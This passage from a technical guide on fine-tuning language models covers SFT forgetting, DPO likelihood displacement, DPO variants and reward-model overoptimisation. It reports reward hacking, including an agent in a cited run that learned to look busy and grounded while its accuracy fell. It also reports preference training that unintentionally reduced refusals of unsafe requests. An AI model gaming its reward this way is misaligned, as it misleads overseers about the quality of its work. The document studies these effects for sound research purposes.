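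The benchmarks used to compare candidates need a mix of formats. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers, but by 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests, so a set of three multiple-choice benchmarks could miss most of the damage. Even a set that is good enough to rank candidates may miss a loss in something it doesn't cover, so the chosen model still needs the full test.

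Detecting forgetting from the training run itself would take even less work. Joshi's team tracked how far the weights moved and the loss on the new task, but neither measure distinguished runs with catastrophic forgetting from runs without it. *RL's Razor* had also found that weight changes were weak predictors of forgetting. Joshi's team did not try KL divergence on the new task, which is easy to record and may give a useful warning. However, Chen's experiments suggest that it can't replace testing the old abilities.

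### When a low learning rate does worse

All of Joshi's models were already instruction-tuned, and the training examples were mostly short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, instead trained Qwen3 14B Base, which had no instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger model. The table shows scores at two learning rates. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the last row is the share of TruthfulQA answers that a judge model rated helpful.

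| Test | Before | 5e-5, one pass | 1e-5, one pass | 1e-5, two passes | 5e-5, eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 90.5% | 82.2% | 88.9% | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 38.2% | 55.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 69.3% | 58.6% | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 54.3% | 40.5% | 41.6% | 68.9% |
| TruthfulQA, helpful | 94.4% | 79.3% | 61.6% | 63.6% | 95.6% |

After one pass through the training data, the lower learning rate gave worse results on every measure. The model had learned less mathematics and lost more of its ability to follow instructions, the reverse of what Joshi's team would predict.

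The last column suggests why. At the higher rate, many scores fell early in training, then recovered and passed their starting point. Answers first grew very long, as the model kept exploring unproductive paths, then became shorter and more accurate. Ren's team concludes that the model learns to imitate the form of long reasoning before it learns to reason that way. If so, a single pass at a low rate ends before the model recovers. A second pass at the low rate restored the MMLU-Pro score but barely changed the IFEval score, and it's unclear whether eight passes would have brought a full recovery.

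The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Joshi's models had finished instruction tuning and could lose the behaviour they had learned, whereas Ren's base model was still learning it. A long reasoning trace is also a bigger change of style than a tool call, so a small change to the weights may not be enough to learn it. Ren's single pass, in batches of 256, took only 80 updates, while two passes over Joshi's chemistry data, in batches of 16, took about 330. At a learning rate of 1e-5, 80 updates change a model much less than 330 do.

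A higher learning rate and longer training aren't always safe either. When Ren and colleagues doubled the rate to 1e-4, held it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. Recovery also depended on the data and the model. Training on human-written solutions of mixed quality led to little or no recovery, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended with marginal gains or losses on every benchmark. Long reasoning training made models worse at refusing harmful requests, even when their other scores recovered.

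A developer adapting a finished chat model with short examples should begin with a low rate and small batches, as Joshi's team suggests. For a base model learning long reasoning, it is better to try higher rates as well, train for several passes and test the old abilities at checkpoints. In this second case, answer length is easy to measure and helps explain a poor score. If answers are still much longer than they will eventually be, the score may only mean that training stopped too soon.

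## Running preference optimisation

SFT makes its example answers more likely, but DPO widens the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so its loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the training pair, some of which may be much worse.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The exact solution to the reward-against-distance objective gives the ideal model $\pi^*$ for any reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that model:

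$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing the normalising factor $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model under training in place of $\pi^*$ and look for the weights that make the recorded preferences most likely:

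$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the changes in their log-probabilities since training began, so $d_w = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$. The quantity inside $\sigma$, the margin, is β times the growth in the gap between the two log-probabilities.

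Each step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, both with weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight starts at 0.5, when the margin is zero. It falls to about 0.05 when the margin reaches 3, and approaches 1 for pairs the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov's team found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 40. The margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 40) = 3, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. By that measure training has gone well, yet the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely ($e^{10}$). The loss would be exactly the same if the preferred answer had risen by 15 and the rejected one had fallen by 15. (Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so in a 200-token answer a fall of 10 makes each token only about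 5% less likely on average.)

Direct preference optimisation can make preferred answers less likely even as it widens their margin over rejected ones. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked this in GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 at the first pass to −280.5 at the hundredth and −308.3 at the thousandth, while that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −334.5 and then −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Logging the two log-probabilities separately is worthwhile because the loss and the margin don't show whether preferred answers are becoming more or less likely.

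### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To show that it doesn't depend on long answers or large datasets, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but harmless variants such as "yes" became more likely. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

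This happens because similar words have similar vectors inside the model. A language model scores each candidate token by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector, and a DPO step moves the state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected one's. In a simplified example, each vector is one number for how affirmative the word is, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the state by −1 − (−2) = +1. This lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

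A second mechanism, the squeezing effect, concerns rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. Lowering one answer's log-probability by gradient descent raises every other answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely answer gains most. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 80% of the time, the preferred answer 15%, a third answer 4% and the rejected answer 1%. One large step against the rejected answer alone raises the most likely answer to 89% and lowers the preferred answer to 8.7%. If the most likely answer instead starts at 45% and the rejected answer at 35%, the same step leaves the preferred answer at about 15%.

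If the model had one set of scores that could move independently, the upward push on the preferred answer would always offset this, and the preferred answer would gain. In a language model, the two pushes act after different words and spread through shared weights, so they don't cancel exactly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why DPO often works better on answers the model has just written, since the rejected answers then already have fairly high probability. For off-policy data, it proposes running SFT on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so the other answers lose probability more slowly during DPO.

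Other papers explain the effect differently. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to lowering the probability of rejected answers, which makes errors grow fastest where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes an optimiser that counteracts this. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of any term for answers outside the preference pairs. These explanations may be compatible, but they suggest different fixes.

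### When training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin's team also found catastrophic displacement in a realistic task. They used DPO to train two chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT, to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The team ranked refusals above non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on test prompts.

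For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. As with the shorter answers "No" and "Never", training the model to prefer one of two similar refusals made it more likely to comply. Training only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal did the same damage.

To find the harmful pairs, the team derived a score from the same theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

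$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_k h_k^- \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h_k^+\Big\|^2$$

The vectors $h_k^+$ and $h_k^-$ are the model's internal states just before the $k$-th token of the preferred and the rejected answer. A high score predicts displacement. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the team trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. Counting the characters or words that differ did not predict displacement, and neither did comparing only the last internal states. Longer rejected answers tend to raise the score, so the team divided out length before using the score as a filter.

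Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. The team also tried adding an SFT term for the preferred answer to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

This also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusals more. A third dataset, with answers from many models and human labels, caused no displacement.

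That last result complicates the advice to train on a model's own answers. The model gives its own answers a high enough probability to limit squeezing, but two samples from it may be nearly the same. The sensible compromise is to let the model write the answers and keep pairs that differ in the quality being taught, such as a refusal and a non-refusal when the target is refusals.

Displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat, where many wordings are equally good and DPO has long improved answers. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are right and changing a single token can make a correct answer wrong. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

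Later work has tested more direct repairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes DPO-Positive (DPOP) as preventing the preferred answer's likelihood from decreasing. In a toy problem in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drove both answers' probabilities to zero, while DPOP kept the preferred answer's probability at its starting value. DPO with the added SFT term raised that probability, as did the paper's own loss, which limits the influence of the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the distance penalty instead. The penalty uses a function of $t$, the ratio of new to old probability, and the paper proves that this function must not reach its minimum below $t=1$ if the penalty is to limit displacement. KL divergence uses $t\log t$, which is lowest at about $t=0.37$, so it fails this condition. The condition is necessary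 but may not be sufficient, and the proof concerns the ideal solution rather than the path that training takes.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs rather than filtering them out, and controls how training uses them. On Llama 3 8B, its method beat both DPOP and adding an SFT term. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the downward push is not purely a defect, because later in training it shapes behaviour on unfamiliar data and may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

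### Choosing β, the number of passes and the data

β sets how far the gap must widen before a pair loses most of its influence. To reach a margin of 3, the gap has to grow by 30 nats at β = 0.1 and by 300 at β = 0.01. A lower β therefore lets the model move further from its reference. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, confirmed that raising β reduced KL divergence. A low β gave better chat scores on a model they had built from the base version of Mistral 7B, despite the larger movement, perhaps because there was little point in staying close to a weak reference. With a stronger starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a high β could work better. A developer who wants to preserve a good chat model should probably start high and lower β only if the behaviour doesn't change enough.

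One pass through the data is a reasonable default. Meng's team tried one, two and three passes with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, and found that one pass with a batch size of 128 generally worked best for every preference method they compared. They used learning rates between 3e-7 and 1e-6, far below the 1e-5 that suits gentle SFT. They found that the choice of rate greatly affected the results and that the best rate differed between methods.

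In preference data, the quality of the preferred answers matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) kept the preferred answers the same while making the rejected ones progressively worse, and found no steady trend in performance. It also argues that DPO becomes close to SFT on the preferred answers when those answers are fixed and the model generates the rejected ones as it trains.

Fresh answers from the model don't guarantee that it keeps its abilities. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran DPO on new answers from the current model, with another model choosing the winner of each pair. With a weak judge, the tuned models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting points while their average on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Strong judges gave more moderate results. For Gemma 2B, the loss under the weak judge averaged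 12.35 points with a standard deviation of 14.08 between seeds, so some runs collapsed and others were barely affected. (Overoptimisation of this kind also has a characteristic curve as training goes on.)

### IPO, SimPO and KTO

Most variants of DPO change one part of its loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the growth in the gap, $d_w - d_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d_w - d_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}$$

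At τ = 0.1, IPO's target is for the gap to grow by 5 nats, so growth of 30, as in the example above, would bring a large penalty. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO because DPO's restraint fails when preferences look one-sided. If everyone prefers one answer, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward, and the ideal DPO solution gives the other answer zero probability whatever β is. Small samples often make preferences look unanimous. An answer that 80% of people prefer will win all of three independent comparisons 51% of the time, and most datasets record only one. Ordinary reinforcement learning suffers less because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly, which keeps the rewards finite.

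IPO's experiments used small artificial problems, not language models. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so bounding that gap doesn't rule out displacement, where the preferred response becomes less likely during training. Razin's team found displacement with IPO.

SimPO removes the reference model and replaces an answer's total log-probability with its average per token:

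$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of β aren't comparable with DPO's: in a 200-token answer, a SimPO β of 2 puts a weight of 0.01 on each token, against 0.1 for a typical DPO run.

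Averaging log-probability matters because longer answers tend to have lower totals. When the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one, training on totals has to inflate the probability of long texts to make up the difference. On the Mistral base model, removing averaging cut SimPO's win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead reduced the win rate to 16.8%. As γ increased, preferred answers became less likely, and the win rate rose at first and then fell.

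Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%, but it also removed the explicit constraint on how far the model moves from its starting point. Meng's team relied on a low learning rate and varied data instead, and the measured KL divergence stayed fairly small. They acknowledge that without the constraint, a model could reach a low loss and still degenerate.

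Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers labelled good or bad rather than on pairs, which suits a product that collects a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. The loss compares an answer's log-probability ratio with a baseline estimated from the model's current KL divergence. Good answers should end up above the baseline and bad ones below it. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, report that it matched or beat DPO in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even with up to 90% fewer good examples. Razin's analysis doesn't cover KTO, so whether displacement occurs in KTO is an open question.

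Meng's team compared all four methods on AlpacaEval 2, adjusting for answer length. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT on the base model | 8.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT on the base model | 6.2% | 18.2% | 14.4% | 14.2% | 22.0% |
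| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 33.1% | 44.7% |

SimPO came first every time in a comparison run by its inventors, who tuned the hyperparameters of every method. Plain DPO always came second among these four. Nearly every preference method the team tried lowered GSM8K scores in at least one setting. The main exception was ORPO, whose training loss includes an SFT term, and this fits the displacement account. Knowledge scores on MMLU fell only slightly.

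### Do the variants really differ?

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran the methods in one codebase with the same data and optimiser. In the main sweep, Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on GSM8K problems with 20 versions of DPO, including the original, five times each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPOP at 53.6%, but neither lead was significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring lower at 38.2%.

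This is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs. With that much variation in both methods, a variant would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold, so the sweep could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4. A bug also kept the random seed from changing the order of the data. In 12 of the 20 versions, all five runs ended with the same loss although their accuracies differed, so it isn't clear what the spread measures. Li later fixed the bug and repeated five of the methods at this size, and they ranked in the same order.

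SimPO probably scored low because Li used a β of 0.1, at most a twentieth of what Meng's team recommends. With Li's target margin (γ) of 0.5, the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as likely on average as the rejected one's ($e^5$) to reach the target. At a β of 2.5, they would only need to be 1.2 times as likely.

Yet the same settings gave the best result at 7 billion parameters. These are the GSM8K scores at each model size, with a dash where Li reports no result.

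| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SFT ranked first among these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and last at 7 billion, while SimPO went from last to first. Li attributes this to model size. LoRA could also explain the change, since Li used it to train the 7-billion models but not the smaller ones, but it made little difference when Li tested it on the 3-billion model.

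Much of the reversal comes from answer format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under a scoring rule that required a fixed format and 62.9% under a more flexible one. At 7 billion parameters, the flexible rule would raise SFT's score by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9, which would shrink SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The strict scores matter if a program will read the answers, but they are poor evidence that SimPO makes a large model better at mathematics.

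Tasks outside the training data are more useful for judging capability loss, and on these, no method at 1.5 billion parameters moved the average of three general benchmarks by more than 0.3 points from the untrained model. But all three were multiple-choice tests, which often miss damage to written answers, and the training was light. The study covers one model family and mostly mathematics, with no coding, instruction following or human preferences. It supports starting with plain DPO and testing at the model size that will be deployed. It doesn't show that every loss function is equally safe, and on one task in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, DPO lowered a small model's score by 30 points.

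### Does changing β cause sudden or lasting damage?

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, January 2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B with DPO at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, for 200 steps of four examples each. It then measured how much more probability each model assigned to the right answer than to a wrong one on 14 fixed questions about logic, arithmetic, format, false claims and negation, so a positive score means the right answer was more probable.

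Mistral's average logic score changed sign several times over a narrow range of β. It was −0.23 at 0.006, +0.16 at 0.008, −0.06 at 0.009 and +0.15 at 0.012, then negative from 0.015 upwards. Pollanen compares this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Qwen changed smoothly, and Llama's logic score stayed negative.

The logic score averages only three questions. Mistral got one of them right at every β and another wrong at every β. It got the third right only at β = 0.001, where the average was −0.65, the lowest in the sweep. So the model favoured the right answer on one question of three at every other β, including the range where logic seemed to appear. The score's standard deviation across repeated runs at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, nearly as large as the highest positive average. The sweep shows that results at one β can vary with the seed, but it doesn't show that an ability switches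 on and off.

Pollanen also found that a larger DPO margin could accompany lower capability. Across the 13 values of β, Llama's margin and logic score had a correlation of −0.91, and choosing the run with the largest margin would have meant choosing the one with the worst logic score. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. The correlation doesn't show how much Llama's logic scores changed, and Pollanen describes them as flat.

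Comparing margins across values of β is also risky. The paper treats a higher β as stronger pressure to change, the opposite of its role in the original objective. Standard DPO software includes β as a factor in the margin. If Pollanen's figures do too, Mistral's margin of 1.4 at β = 0.0005 means that the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 2,800 nats, while the larger margin of 8.3 at β = 0.1 means that it grew by only 83. This difference in units is enough to justify the advice not to select β by margin.

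The most worrying claim is that damage remains after β returns to a safer value. Pollanen trained Mistral at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and separately at 0.02 for 200 steps followed by 0.01 for another 200. Over five seeds, logic scores averaged +0.29 on the first path and −0.12 on the second. Format scores were also lower on the second path, at −1.02 against −0.76. For the difference in logic scores, a paired t-test gave p = 0.032, but a rank test, which assumes less about the data, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs.

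The second path had twice as many training steps, so the extra training could have caused the loss even if the higher β had no lasting effect. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a third set of runs, with 400 steps at β = 0.01 throughout.

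## Deciding how far to push the optimisation

During preference training, the reward model's score can keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better, so a developer can't use the score alone to decide when to stop. Researchers have found that true quality rises and then falls along fairly regular curves, and in 2026 a team at MIT proved a limit on the gain that a given amount of preference data can support. Neither result gives developers a stopping point before training, so they still have to find it by testing checkpoints along the way.

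*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical failure in a training run that rewarded an agent for how it behaved. Early on, reward and accuracy rose together. By step 1,000 the reward had reached about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look busy and well grounded while getting more answers wrong. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

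### Why score and quality separate

Some of the gap is ordinary noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors:

$$\text{expected gain in quality} = \text{gain in score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

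If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that noise of this kind can't make quality fall. Quality would keep rising, half as fast as the score.

Quality falls only if the link between score and quality weakens as the answers change. A reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote. If the longer ones were usually better, it may learn to reward length, and the tuned model will then write answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Gao's team had seen this happen with InstructGPT-style training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

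Having too few comparisons can produce even larger errors. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a true reward of 0. People compare the good answer with one bad answer 1,000 times and with the other only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the bad answer. If it does, the reward that best fits the data is infinitely higher for that bad answer than for the good one. This is the same small-sample problem that led to IPO. With ten bad answers, each compared once with the good one, the chance that at least one would be preferred to it is 96%.

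Zhu's team proposes gradually replacing each recorded choice with the reward model's estimate of how likely that choice was. The model still learns the right probabilities for pairs with many comparisons, while pairs compared only once have little influence.

### Two curves for true quality

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team used 90% of these choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each of them. They treated the large model's score as the measure of true quality and the small model's score as the proxy.

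They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, and separately using best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling involves no training. The model generates $n$ answers, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of $n$ makes that answer likelier by a factor of $n\,u^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the picked answers gives

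$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Answers per prompt | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence in nats | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

True quality followed a different curve for each method. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the starting model was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

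Here α is roughly how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting each slope to zero gives the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
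| KL divergence where the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

For best-of-n with illustrative coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and falls to zero at 25 nats. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 answers per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. With these coefficients, nobody would run best-of-n far enough to lose the whole gain, but training has no similar built-in limit.

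Both curves are fairly flat near the top. Stopping best-of-n at half the ideal KL divergence keeps 91% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the ideal keeps 83%. A developer who is unsure should therefore stop early, especially since moving further from the original model may also weaken other skills.

The position of the peak is harder to predict for reinforcement learning, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats if β = 0.5 and at 20.1 nats if β = 0.4. A small error in a curve fitted to the start of a run could therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

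Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β. More preference data generally gave higher true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference.

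Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model didn't overoptimise sooner. It started at a higher quality and gained less from the optimisation. The team tested only those two sizes.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO can be pushed too far in much the same way, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

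As KL divergence from the starting model grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse, so even the usual single pass through the data can be too much training. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from their starting point and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept models closer to their starting point, and its 6.9-billion-parameter version showed little or no decline.

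Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. A curve quadratic in $d$, which is the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, did about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which of Gao's formulas is right, and the formulas' predictions can differ beyond the tested range.

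The training loss didn't help find the peak. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of preference pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. Penalising long answers didn't prevent the decline.

Rafailov's team attributes the decline to the same freedom that lets preferred answers lose probability during DPO. For example, a dataset might contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring answer A to answer B and the other preferring B to A. The loss is then equally low whether the model gives each answer half the time or almost always writes a third answer that nobody has judged.

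### A limit set by the amount of preference data

Gao's team couldn't find a clean formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, and it is the closest thing so far to a rule for how far to push the optimisation.

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes each answer suitable with probability $p$. People have compared $M$ pairs of answers, and the tuned model may use those comparisons in any way it likes, as long as it stays within $K$ nats of the original model on average. The gain in true reward, Δ, then satisfies

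$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once through the KL budget and once through the data. The budget part rests on a general inequality: for any quantity $f$, its average under the tuned model is at most the KL divergence plus $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{f}]$ under the original model. The original model picks answers without knowing their rewards, so the reward of its answer, measured from the mean, follows a bell curve. Putting $t$ times that reward in place of $f$ gives

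$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answers, so choosing one of the others brings no expected gain. The model can therefore do no better than pick the best of the suitable answers that people compared. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. With a small allowance for prompts that have no suitable compared answer, the data part is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

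The two limits meet at $K=\log(1+2pM)$, and a budget larger than this can't raise the ceiling on the gain. If $p$ is 0.01, then 3,000 comparisons support a budget of about 4.1 nats and 300,000 support about 8.7. These budgets correspond to best-of-n sampling with about 165 and 16,000 answers per prompt. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling from 2.9σ to 4.2σ, or by about 45%.

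Noisy labels don't change this ceiling. Aouad's team also proves that a gain of the same general form is achievable, but only for a well-chosen set of comparisons and with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. In the example with 300,000 comparisons, the first of these logarithms is only 2.0 nats. The theory therefore leaves a wide gap between the budget that can be proven worth using and the budget beyond which any increase is useless.

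To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to compare pairs of answers from a small Qwen model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and either applied best-of-n or reweighted the answers according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. They recorded the highest true reward that each proxy could reach.

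That peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fits explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across proxy sizes, both methods, and clean or noisy labels. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. These two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because $\sqrt{\log M}$ only goes from 2.5 to 3.6, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the larger proxies with clean labels.

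These fits are good evidence that more preference data brings sharply diminishing returns. They support the rule about the budget only indirectly, because they describe how high the peak is, while the rule is about the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

### Why the formula gives no usable budget

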